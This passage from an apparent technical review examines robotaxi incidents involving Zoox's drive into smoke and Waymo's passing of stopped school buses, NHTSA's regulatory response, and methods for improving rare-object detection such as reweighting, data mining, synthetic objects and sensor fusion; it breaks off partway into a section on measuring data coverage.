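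Of the incidents here, a Zoox taxi's entry into a fire scene on 20 June 2026 looks most like a recognition failure. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene, which nobody had yet marked off with cones. The taxi, which had no passengers, drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's report doesn't name a city, but The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

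Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That wording covers both a failure to perceive smoke and a failure to act on seeing it. Zoox left the cause field on the recall form blank, although it writes that it spent more than two weeks investigating the root cause.

A scarcity of training examples is a plausible cause, since few recordings of ordinary traffic contain a burning building. But the update "enhances existing capability" for smoke, so the developers had already given it some attention. The sensors may also have contributed, because smoke blocks a camera's view and scatters lidar pulses. Even so, a system that recognised the smoke as a hazard could have stopped short of whatever lay behind it without seeing through it. Developers also have a reason to make software ignore some lidar returns from vapour, because cars would otherwise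 brake for exhaust fumes and steam from manholes. It is not publicly known whether Zoox's software did this.

Zoox released its update on 15 July but did not say whether it contained a retrained model, a new rule or both. The company also strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, which reduces the risk without improving recognition.

The absence of another such event would prove little for a long time. If events happen at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in a period $t$ is

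$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Zoox reports one event in the roughly twelve weeks that the affected software was in use. If events continued at that rate and the fleet stayed the same size, the chance of seeing none would fall to 5% after about 36 weeks.

Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before NHTSA sent a stern letter to the industry, though news coverage presented the recall as following the letter. NHTSA received the first version of the report on the day it sent the letter. Zoox had, however, been discussing the event with the agency for weeks.

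### Waymo and stopped school buses

The fullest public record concerns school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red signals are on. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi stopped at a bus that was letting children off. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, says that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

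In Austin, cameras on the school buses record passing cars. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations by self-driving taxis between the start of the school year and late November, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to an interaction between a long-standing rule in its software and a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. The rule was that its cars should not impede priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The new prediction method arrived with a release of 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With it, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting at a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the taxi drove on to clear the path.

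On this account, the taxis had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so perception was not the main problem. Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying put. That fix doesn't obviously require new images of school buses. The prediction method may still have a data problem. If it is a trained model, and its training recordings contain few buses that stand still for a minute with children around them, it could easily mistake a loading bus for one about to leave. The recall report doesn't describe how the method works or what data, if any, Waymo trained it on.

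The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* attributes the problem more broadly to Waymo's attempts to make its cars drive more assertively and to the cars picking up bad human habits. This is consistent with a rule that prioritizes keeping traffic moving over waiting, but the recall report describes one faulty interaction rather than a general policy.

### Whether the violations stopped

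Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations it reported came after Waymo said in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because installation had only begun on 5 November.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defect office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's police said Waymo refused to stop (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the update, so the recall only recorded a repair that had been made.

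Waymo's recall report also doesn't explain every citation. It links 12 to the faulty interaction, all from before 15 November, but the district's police had issued 20 by then.

By 23 January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). That is four more in about nine weeks, of which perhaps six were school weeks. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, six school weeks would have produced nine violations on average, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 5%. The update probably helped, but it didn't end the violations.

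One of the four was the incident of 12 January, when a taxi passed a loading school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the taxi, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop, and that three cars then passed the bus. The taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker answered "No". The taxi then drove past the extended stop arms, and a fifth car followed it.

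Whether more training data would have helped depends on why the taxi asked a person about the bus's signals. It had evidently recognised something like a school bus. If it asked because its model was unsure of strobing red lights, more recordings of them might have let it decide correctly by itself. If it routinely asks whenever other drivers behave as though a bus were inactive, its perception may have been fine. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman also thinks the recall did not fully fix the problem.

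The most direct test of whether data would help is to film the district's own buses with their signals on and off, from many angles and in different light, retrain the model on the footage, and compare it with the original. Neither Waymo's recall report nor the NTSB's preliminary account mentions recordings made with the district, so neither offers this comparison.

The violations continued. Talk 1370, an Austin radio station, reports one on 25 March that the NTSB added to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, because most of the incidents it had identified in its investigation happened after the update was complete. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to find what caused the later incidents. Waymo had not replied to Engadget when it published *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop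 signs*.

Most of the violations could have come after the update even if it made them less frequent. The 19 violations counted in Austin before the update occurred over about 13 weeks, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query, including some 35 to 40 weeks of school. At 0.6 violations a week, less than half the earlier rate, those school weeks would produce more than 20. NHTSA's summary gives neither the total nor the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

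### The test applied

Waymo's other recalls of 2026 also appear to involve both failures to respond and failures to recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, so detection worked at least in part. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars failed to recognise motorway construction zones or closed ramps, according to *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026). That may be a perception failure, but a news summary is weak evidence for it.

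Set side by side, the incidents at emergency scenes and school buses look like this:

| Incident | Did perception fail? | Did new data mend it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise and fire engine, 2023 | No, according to Cruise | Unknown | Blocked view, wrong prediction |
| Waymo and ambulance, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Planning, remote advice |
| Zoox and smoke, 2026 | Probably | Unknown; Zoox updated its software | Effect of smoke on sensors, no cones |
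| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Mostly not | Waymo changed a priority | Prediction method and planning rule |
| Waymo and school bus, 12 January 2026 | Possibly, on the signals | Unknown | Wrong remote answer |

No incident passes the whole test. The school-bus failures of autumn 2025 come closest to clearly failing it, because Waymo gives a specific explanation that doesn't depend on recognition. For the other incidents, the record is too incomplete to tell, though a shortage of data may well have contributed to Zoox's case.

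### The regulator's letter of July 2026

NHTSA does not separate these causes. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other first responders over several months. NHTSA (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, and cars that failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter names no company and gives no number of incidents.

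Morrison calls the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, uses the term for both incomplete specifications and components that perform too poorly. The letter doesn't cite the standard, but its use of the term is similarly broad and would include both a detector that misses smoke and a rule that makes a car park in front of an ambulance.

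The letter then states that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". This can be true even though ambulances are extremely rare in the dataset counts, because scenes that fill a tiny share of the recordings can still be routine for a company with a large fleet. Suppose a car meets an emergency scene once in 5,000 miles and takes a minute to pass it. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is one minute in 15,000 of its recordings. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet 400 such scenes in that week. Rarity is therefore a weaker excuse, since the same fleet could record thousands of examples in a year.

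In its July letter to developers, NHTSA wrote that it "will schedule meetings" with them "by month's end to hear your solutions". The wording doesn't make clear whether the meetings had to take place in July or only be scheduled by then, and the letter sets no date for finished repairs. Press reports differ on the deadline. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) gives it correctly, while Stumpf, in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, mistakenly writes that NHTSA would set up the meetings by the end of the year. According to KJZZ (2026), developers had to present a solution by the end of July.

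NHTSA does not appear to have published an account of the meetings by December 2026. On 30 July it announced a package of measures that mostly make it easier to put driverless cars on the road. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a new public docket for federal guidance, including guidance on interactions with emergency responders. It also describes a bill in Congress that would require emergency hotlines, areas that cars must avoid on request, and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA's package also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year for two years, two weeks after the recall for smoke became public. However, Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that the exemption comes with extra oversight and that Zoox still needed permission from the states.

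Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that Morrison told Reuters the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued. In its national strategy of 3 September, the US Department of Transportation promises further defect investigations and recalls, but the strategy creates no binding obligations, as Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) points out. The recall query on school buses is the clearest later enforcement action. None of the ten newest investigations in the agency's database, opened between 23 October and 19 November, is about emergency scenes.

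### A good average and a repeated failure

The operators respond by citing their overall safety records. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). It also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In its recall report, Waymo said that the fault caused no collisions. Zoox writes that the smoke event is the only one of its kind it has had.

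These replies can all be true without answering the regulator. A fleet's overall injury rate $R$ is an average over situations,

$$R = \sum_k q_k r_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of miles driven in situation $k$ and $r_k$ is the injury rate there. Take the human rate as 1, so that Waymo's is 1/12, or 0.083. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that the cars are fifty times as dangerous as a human driver on those miles. This adds 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 to the average, which rises to 0.088. The company could still claim eleven times fewer injuries than human drivers, and the children at the bus stop would be at far greater risk.

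The figures for school buses are invented, and the true risk may be low. Waymo's cars kept detecting and avoiding pedestrians as they passed the buses, according to its recall report. Waymo may also be right in claiming that its cars do better than human drivers in this situation. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Checking the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how often each drove past. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

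Some of the harm that worries NHTSA would not appear in crash statistics. A taxi may block an ambulance without touching it, which delays the patient's treatment but adds nothing to the company's collision count. A taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted either.

Waymo's taxis share their software, so a fault found in one is probably present in thousands and will recur wherever the same conditions do, whereas one person who drives past a stopped school bus reveals little about other drivers. A single update can also repair the whole fleet, which makes it harder to excuse a failure that continues for months after the company has identified it, however few injuries the fleet causes elsewhere.

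## Ways to improve performance on rare cases

If a fleet keeps making the same mistake because its detector misses something rare, the developers have to improve the detector before they can send out a repair. They can give more weight to the rare examples they already have, search their recordings for new ones, generate artificial ones, or use a model that learned about the object from other data. All of these methods have produced measured gains, but the gains are hard to compare because the studies test different classes and use different sensors and outside training data.

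### Giving rare examples more weight

The simplest method is oversampling, which shows the training program each rare example several times. On average this has the same effect as multiplying the loss on those examples by a weight. If $\alpha_c$ is the weight for class $c$, training lowers

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{y_i}\,\ell_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the class of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ the loss on it. Developers can also undersample, which means leaving out some of the common examples. Fan and colleagues did both at Aurora. They doubled the examples of emergency vehicles with a lit bulb and kept only a fifth of the others. If every vehicle in their data supplies equally many images, this raised the share of lit emergency vehicles from about 3% to 22%.

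Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so it weights examples by difficulty instead of class. Aurora used it along with resampling. However, focal loss also gives more weight to distant or half-hidden cars, because they are difficult too.

Logit adjustment corrects the odds that a model has learned from ordinary traffic. If a class has share $\pi_c$ in the training data and share $q_c$ in the place where the car is driving, the corrected logit is

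$$z'_c = z_c + \ln\frac{q_c}{\pi_c}.$$

Developers rarely know $q_c$, so they usually treat all classes as equally common and subtract $\ln \pi_c$. In the earlier example, a model trained on one ambulance per 1,000 vans gave the white vehicle a 9% probability of being an ambulance. This adjustment multiplies the odds by 1,000 and raises the probability to 99%. That is close to the correct 95% at an emergency scene, but on an ordinary street the adjusted model will raise many false alarms.

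With only two classes, the adjustment leaves the average precision (AP) unchanged and has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. A second version adds $\ln\pi_c$ to the logits during training and omits it afterwards. This version can do more than lower the threshold because it changes what the network learns.

Repeating rare examples or increasing their weight in the loss does not add new ones. If the training program repeats each of 20 ambulance examples 50 times, the model trains on 1,000 examples, but they show the same 20 vehicles, so any livery missing from the original set is still missing. If one of the 20 is a mislabelled van, that error is also repeated 50 times. Once the network has memorised the 20 ambulances, multiplying its loss on them by 50 changes very little because that loss is already close to zero.

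Ma and colleagues discuss CBGS, an earlier method that repeats lidar scans containing rare objects and pastes copies of those objects into other scenes. On nuScenes, it works well for bicycles and construction vehicles, which have thousands of labelled examples, but does not significantly improve results for debris and pushchairs. Giving rare classes more weight in training can help a model learn from variety already in the recordings, but a class with only a few hundred labelled boxes may not have much variety.

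Another way to improve performance with the same labels is to train the detector on how the classes are related. Ma and colleagues gave each object three labels, so that a pushchair was also a "pedestrian" (the group nuScenes puts it in) and an "object". Features that the network learns from half a million other objects can then help it detect pushchairs. The AP for pushchairs rose from 4.3 to 8.7, and the mean over the six rarest classes rose from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still very poor. Common classes also improved slightly.

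### Mining the fleet's recordings

Data mining means searching recorded driving for rare or difficult examples to label and add to the training set. Aurora's developers run their current model on newly collected recordings to find every event in which it detects an active emergency vehicle. People label these events, including the ones the model got wrong. The developers then add them to the training set, retrain the model, and repeat the search with the new model.

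Fan and colleagues measured the effect of mining on top of data augmentation, which creates altered versions of existing examples. Their augmentation was modest. It varied the position and size of the box around each active emergency vehicle, so the model saw the same vehicle cropped in slightly different ways. To compare the models they used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

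at whichever threshold made it highest:

| Training | Change in best F1 | Change in precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | +3.11% | +5.3% |
| With augmentation and mined examples | +5.73% | +10.4% |

The mined examples nearly doubled the number of vehicles. About half of the total gain therefore came from augmentation, which needed no new labels.

Aurora published only these relative changes, and their practical meaning depends on the starting point. If the first model had a precision of 80% at 80% recall, it raised 20 false alarms for every 80 emergency vehicles it found. An improvement of 10.4% would bring precision to 88% and cut the false alarms to about 11. From a starting precision of 60%, the same improvement would cut them only from 53 to 41. Aurora also published no comparison with a model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen new vehicles, so some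 of the gain may come simply from having more data.

Many of the mined events are hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the target class but do not belong to it. Aurora's include brake lights, construction vehicles and sun reflections that its first model had misclassified. The retrained model correctly rejected examples of all three. A construction vehicle with an amber beacon produces a large loss, and to reduce that loss the network must learn some difference between the beacon and an ambulance's lights. A parked grey saloon adds very little to training on emergency lights because the model already rejects it with confidence.

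Mining with the current model can only return what the model already detects. Suppose a fleet passes 100 active emergency vehicles, 90 of a familiar kind and 10 with a livery and lamps that are rare in the training data. If the model detects 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the others, the search returns 81 and 1. The unfamiliar kind made up 10% of the vehicles the fleet passed but makes up only 1.2% of those the developers add to the training set. The cycle makes the model better at recognising familiar vehicles but adds few examples of unfamiliar ones.

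Aurora's search also ignored vehicles outside the forward camera's view and those less than 18 pixels wide. An ambulance coming up from behind would never enter the cycle, even if the model could recognise it.

Developers can lower the threshold during the search, which finds more unfamiliar vehicles but also produces many more false alarms for people to review. They can also search using another signal, such as Waymo's rarity estimate, which identifies objects that the detector has found but that look unlike the rest of its training data. A microphone that picks up a siren could be used to flag video for labelling even if the camera model detected nothing, but this would miss an ambulance with its siren off.

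A bigger model can also do the searching, because it doesn't have to run in real time. Yang and colleagues say that *FOMO-3D* is too slow for a moving car and suggest using it to label recordings. Its two pretrained image models take 1.6 seconds for each image and 0.8 seconds for each square crop. nuScenes has six cameras, and the method cuts each image into two crops, so a single moment of driving would take about 20 seconds to process on one graphics card. That is too slow for braking, but a company could run it on selected recordings.

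### Searching by description or example

Retrieval goes further and lets a person ask for something that no detector in the car has a class for. As in an open-vocabulary detector, a model such as CLIP turns phrases and pictures into lists of numbers, but here each whole image gets a single list, $v$. The search program ranks the images by how closely $v$ points in the same direction as the query's list, $u$:

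$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The query can be a phrase, such as "ambulance at night", or a picture of a particular ambulance, which the model converts in the same way. A picture is better for things that are hard to describe, like one town's paint scheme.

Checking only the highest-ranked images could save a lot of labour. At the speed of the people who searched every image for SearchAD, checking the top 2,000 for one query would take about 35 hours. But this would miss any examples in lower-ranked images. A distant ambulance takes up only a few pixels in a picture that is mostly road and buildings, so the list of numbers for the whole picture may barely reflect it. Comparing the query with crops around each detected object would help, but only if a detector has drawn a box around the ambulance.

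Peri treats this kind of search as the main use for detectors that are good at rare classes. He argues that finding rare but dangerous events in recordings depends on recognising the rare objects in them. To show that retrieval improves a car's perception, researchers still have to retrain the detector on the retrieved images and compare it with a copy retrained on the same number of random images.

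### Copying and generating objects

If the recordings contain too few examples, developers can create more. In the usual copy-and-paste method for lidar, a program stores the points inside each labelled box and inserts them into other scenes during training. This breaks accidental links between an object and its surroundings. For example, an ambulance recorded only on a wet road can then appear on dry ones. But it is the same ambulance each time, and the program usually checks only that the new spot is empty, so it may put the vehicle somewhere no ambulance would be.

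Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, generate new objects for cameras and lidar together. Making one takes about four seconds on a data-centre graphics card and goes roughly as follows for a construction vehicle:

1. A model trained on images and text proposes a specific type, such as a bulldozer or a crane, with a description and realistic dimensions.
2. The program picks a random position in a real scene and works out which part of the camera image the vehicle would cover. An image generator paints the vehicle into that region, so that it fits the light and the street around it.
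3. Another image-and-text model checks the result. It has to confirm that the vehicle is of the intended type, that its size and position make sense in the scene, and that the picture has no visible flaws.
4. A depth model estimates how far away each pixel of the vehicle is, which turns the picture into a cloud of points. The program scales the cloud to the right height and thins it out to match the beams of the real lidar.
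5. A second check rejects the object if it has fewer than five points, or if its length, width or height differs from the expected value by more than half.

The second check catches a common error in depth estimates, in which points near the object's edge spread out behind it, so that a bulldozer appears ten metres long. Between 71% and 77% of the roughly 550,000 objects generated for nuScenes passed both checks, depending on the models used for checking and depth estimation.

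Lee and colleagues then trained detectors with the accepted objects and tested them on real recordings. They tried four combinations of models, so the table gives ranges of AP:

| Training | Construction vehicle | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector, copy-and-paste | 21.9 | 68.7 | 57.1 |
| Lidar detector, *VERIA* | 23.2–24.8 | 69.3–69.7 | 58.1–59.9 |
| Camera and lidar detector, original | 28.4 | 69.9 | 54.0 |
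| Camera and lidar detector, *VERIA* | 30.1–31.3 | 71.8–73.2 | 58.8–60.3 |

The gains are real but small for the lidar detector. An earlier method, PGT-Aug, which pastes in three-dimensional reconstructions of real objects, did about as well, with 24.2, 68.7 and 59.9. The gains look larger for the detector that also uses cameras, but its baseline may be weaker, because the original version seems to have trained without copy-and-paste, which is hard to do consistently in images and lidar at once. Any reasonable method of adding bicycles might have produced some of the five-point gain for bicycles.

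In two of the combinations, using both checks raised the lidar detector's AP for bicycles from 55.9 to 58.1 and from 56.1 to 59.8. Without the checks, the objects gave worse results than plain copy-and-paste. The detector with cameras depended less on the checks, and even unchecked objects raised its AP for bicycles above 57.

On Lyft, another driving dataset, the lidar detector's AP rose from 5.1 to about 6 for bicycles and from 4.4 to between 4.6 and 5.5 for motorcycles. These scores are so low that the detector is very unlikely to be usable for either class, even with the method.

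The study does not test ambulances. Lee and colleagues left out the emergency vehicles in Lyft's dataset because the test recordings contain only one, filmed over many nearly identical frames. The three classes they added to nuScenes are only moderately rare, and none is among Ma and colleagues' six rarest.

A generator might also do worse on the most unusual vehicles. *VERIA* uses typical dimensions, based on a real product, and rejects generated examples that do not match. This helps remove errors, but it also pushes the added examples towards ordinary members of the class. Lee and colleagues mention severely damaged vehicles as a case that their tests barely cover. An ambulance lying on its side could fail the size check even if the generator drew it perfectly, because its height and width would be swapped.

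### Combining a lidar detector with a better-trained image detector

Pictures of ambulances and pushchairs also exist outside driving companies' datasets, but most pictures come without lidar data. A network that takes in both sensors at once normally needs recordings from both. Late fusion trains an image detector and a lidar detector separately and combines only their outputs, so the image detector can learn from any labelled pictures.

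Ma and colleagues combined CenterPoint, a lidar detector, with DINO, an image detector. DINO first trained on the general photographs of ImageNet and COCO, then on images from nuScenes and nuImages. COCO alone has 330,000 images, against 144,000 in nuScenes, and its flat boxes are much cheaper to draw than boxes in three dimensions. The fusion works like this:

1. Both detectors process the same moment. The program projects each lidar box onto the camera image and pairs it with an image box if the two overlap enough.
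2. It deletes image boxes that have no lidar partner. It keeps lidar boxes that have no image partner but multiplies their confidence by 0.4.
3. If the two detectors disagree on the class, it keeps the position from lidar and takes the class and the confidence from the image. If lidar finds a "car" and the image detector outputs "emergency vehicle" at 0.6, the result is an emergency vehicle at 0.6 in the place where lidar found it.
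4. If they agree, it combines their scores.

The last step assumes that, for a given class $c$, errors from the two sensors are independent. The combined probability is then

$$P(c\mid x_1,x_2) \propto \frac{P(c\mid x_1)\,P(c\mid x_2)}{P(c)},$$

where $x_1$ is the image and $x_2$ the lidar scan. Dividing by $P(c)$ matters most for rare classes. Suppose the image detector gives "emergency vehicle" a probability of 60% and lidar gives it 20%. If one vehicle in 100 is an emergency vehicle, both figures are far above what one would expect by chance, and the combined probability is 97%. If one in ten is, the same two figures combine to 77%. Ma and colleagues did not count the classes to get $P(c)$ but chose the values that gave the best results. They also had to rescale the scores first, because lidar detectors tend to be underconfident.

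The mean AP (mAP) on the six rarest classes was 20.0, compared with 12.8 for BEVFusion, the best earlier detector on those classes. Both detectors use cameras and lidar, and both results cover the same 18 classes, but the training data differed. Before Ma and colleagues added nuImages and refined the scores, their fusion reached 14.4, only slightly ahead of BEVFusion. (Elsewhere they report 16.7 for a similar combination, without specifying its training images.) A good part of the lead therefore comes from the extra images. The method is designed to use such images, but the difference in training data means that 12.8 and 20.0 do not compare the two designs on equal terms.

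The choice of lidar detector hardly mattered. When Ma and colleagues replaced CenterPoint with the lidar-only version of CMT, which scored 1.1 on the rare classes by itself, the fused system scored 20.2 on them. The image detector provided nearly all of the ability to classify rare objects, and lidar mainly supplied their positions.

Late fusion has drawbacks. The AP for trucks fell from 63.4 to 60.6, presumably because the image detector sometimes replaced a correct lidar label with a wrong one. For objects less than 40% visible, recall fell from 66% with CenterPoint alone to 49%, probably because the image detector often produced no matching detection. The method is also sensitive to errors in the measured angle between the sensors. An error of one degree lowered the mAP over all 18 classes from 51.4 to 48.7, while CMT lost only 0.1. Because late fusion deletes image boxes that have no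 matching lidar detection, it also discards an ambulance that the image detector recognises at a distance where lidar returns too few points.

### Detectors that learned from the web

*FOMO-3D*, by Yang and colleagues, keeps those distant detections. OWLv2 first draws boxes in the camera image. A second pretrained model, Metric3D, estimates the distance of every pixel, so the system can place each box in three dimensions without lidar. Because these distances can be several metres off, another network searches along the line of sight for the most likely position. The final stage refines the candidates from both sensors, using OWLv2's internal features and the lidar data.

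Most of the method's gain in mAP over a lidar-only version comes from the final stage:

| Version of *FOMO-3D* | Rare classes | Common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 10.6 | 76.3 |
| OWLv2's features in the final stage | 24.7 | 80.1 |
| The same, plus candidates from the camera | 27.6 | 79.9 |

Better naming of objects that lidar had already found thus accounts for about 14 points, and finding additional ones for about three.

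Pretrained models are not enough by themselves. Yang and colleagues also added OWLv2 and Metric3D to an older method, which only deletes lidar detections that no camera detection supports. Its score on the rare classes rose from 9.4 to 13.4, half of what *FOMO-3D* achieved with the same two models. On the company's own motorway recordings, which reach out to 230 metres, their version of late fusion with OWLv2 scored an AP of 58.3 for people, compared with 58.4 for lidar alone and 68.7 for *FOMO-3D*. Yang and colleagues attribute late fusion's failure to dense traffic, where vehicles hide one another and the program pairs the wrong boxes. They built both systems, so the comparison may favour *FOMO-3D*.

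In *SemLT3D*, Vo and colleagues use CLIP to train an object detector for cars without lidar. A program crops each labelled object out of the picture, and CLIP compares the crop with the name of every class. A crop of a police officer might match "police officer" best and "construction worker" nearly as well. Training then pushes the detector's features for that object towards the same pattern of similarities, so the detector learns which classes are alike as well as which one is correct. The car does not need CLIP's image model while driving, and the detector runs only 9% slower than the original.

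The second part of *SemLT3D* splits one layer of the network into several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each object to the experts that suit it. Doing this in the ordinary way cut the mAP on the rare classes from 3.2 to 0.3. Choosing experts by how well each object matches the class names raised it to 2.3. Teaching by CLIP alone gave 5.8, so the teaching accounts for most of the final score of 6.0.

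| Detector | Sensors | Data added to nuScenes | Rare classes | Common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Cameras, lidar | None reported | 12.8 | 75.5 |
| Late fusion, before nuImages | Cameras, lidar | ImageNet, COCO | 14.4 | 77.1 |
| Late fusion, final | Cameras, lidar | ImageNet, COCO, nuImages | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| *FOMO-3D* | Cameras, lidar | Over 10 billion image–text pairs | 27.6 | 79.9 |
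| StreamPETR | Cameras | None reported | 3.2 | 53.3 |
| *SemLT3D* | Cameras | CLIP's captioned images | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| *SemLT3D*, larger network | Cameras | CLIP's images, further web images | 20.8 | 62.1 |

Vo and colleagues built their detector by modifying StreamPETR, so the improvement from 3.2 to 6.0 is a fair measure of their method. Their larger version scores 20.8, but they do not report how StreamPETR performs with the same larger network, so we can't tell how much of that gain comes from their method. They also write that the larger version beats BEVFusion by 10.17 points without expensive lidar, but they are comparing it with the lidar-only version of BEVFusion, which scored 10.6. Its lead over the version that uses both lidar and cameras is eight points, which is still impressive for a system that has to estimate every distance from pictures.

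### Adapting a model with a few examples

Developers and people on the web use words differently, which affected *FOMO-3D* too. Yang and colleagues found that OWLv2 confused trucks with trailers, which people on the web often describe in similar terms. The list of search phrases can also omit a type of vehicle. To find emergency vehicles, they used "a police vehicle" and "an ambulance". That suits nuScenes, which has no class for fire engines, but a company that copied the list would not be searching for fire engines.

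Peri proposes adapting a detector with a few pictures and a written description of each class, much as labelling companies instruct new staff. His test lets a developer start from a detector trained on any outside data, but fixes the number of labelled pictures for adapting it. For example, a developer might supply ten pictures of local ambulances and a note that private clinics' vans do not count as ambulances.

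Adapting a model with ten pictures works only if it can already roughly recognise the object. The pictures can then indicate which objects the developers want, out of those it recognises, but they are too few to teach it what ambulances look like in general, as are 20 pictures repeated many times. If all ten come from one city, the adapted model may become worse at recognising ambulances in other cities.

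### A shorter tail in a different place

Udandarao and colleagues found that models trained on captioned web images also do worse on concepts that are rare in those images. Using such a model therefore helps when an object is rare in driving data but common on the web. Many objects fit this description, because the chance that a recording car passes an ambulance, for example, has little to do with how often people photograph ambulances. If 1,000 kinds of object are too rare in a company's recordings and the web has plenty of pictures of 900 of them, using the model reduces the company's list to 100.

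Results on nuScenes suggest that the extra pictures help some classes more than others. Detection improved a great deal for pushchairs and children, which are common in photographs, but not for debris, which people rarely mention in captions. The AP for debris was 6.8 both with Ma and colleagues' late fusion and with DeepInteraction, which did not use the extra pictures. Yang and colleagues did not use OWLv2 to detect debris or barriers because it produced too many false detections of both. For shopping trolleys, bins and similar objects, *FOMO-3D* scored 50.0, eight points below late fusion.

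Ambulances should be among the objects that benefit, since they appear in news pictures, films and toy catalogues. This is largely untested, because *FOMO-3D* reports no separate score for emergency vehicles and the late-fusion score for them mostly reflects police cars.

Objects that a borrowed model still misses are harder to deal with than those it handles, because several remedies fail on them together. For example, a rural ambulance service's vehicles might hardly appear on the web. A search for "ambulance" may then rank them low, an image generator will seldom produce one, and the model that checks the generated images may reject the few that are produced. These models all learned from similar collections of web images, so using all of them gives little extra protection. The developers would have to send a car to record those ambulances where they drive.

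## Measuring whether the data cover enough

A company that sends a car to record a rural service's ambulances has to decide when it has recorded enough. There is no complete list of what might turn up on the road, so the company can't check its recordings against one. Statistical methods can estimate how much is still missing from a log, but each depends on conditions that driving often doesn't meet.

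### An average that barely moves

Suppose a test contains 100,000 objects, 50 of them ambulances, and a detector recognises 95% of each kind. After an update, it misses every ambulance but recognises other objects as well as before. The overall share of recognised objects falls from 95.00% to 94.95%. A developer could easily attribute that drop to chance, or never see it if the update also made the detector slightly better at recognising cars.

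Averaging over classes, as mAP does, helps reveal missed ambulances only if they have their own class. In the 18-class version of nuScenes, ambulances share a class with police vehicles and make up about 7% of that class's boxes. Missing every ambulance would lower recall for the class by at most seven percentage points, and mean recall over all 18 classes by at most 0.4 points.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, write the general case as

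$$\text{Acc} = (1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{supported}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}},$$

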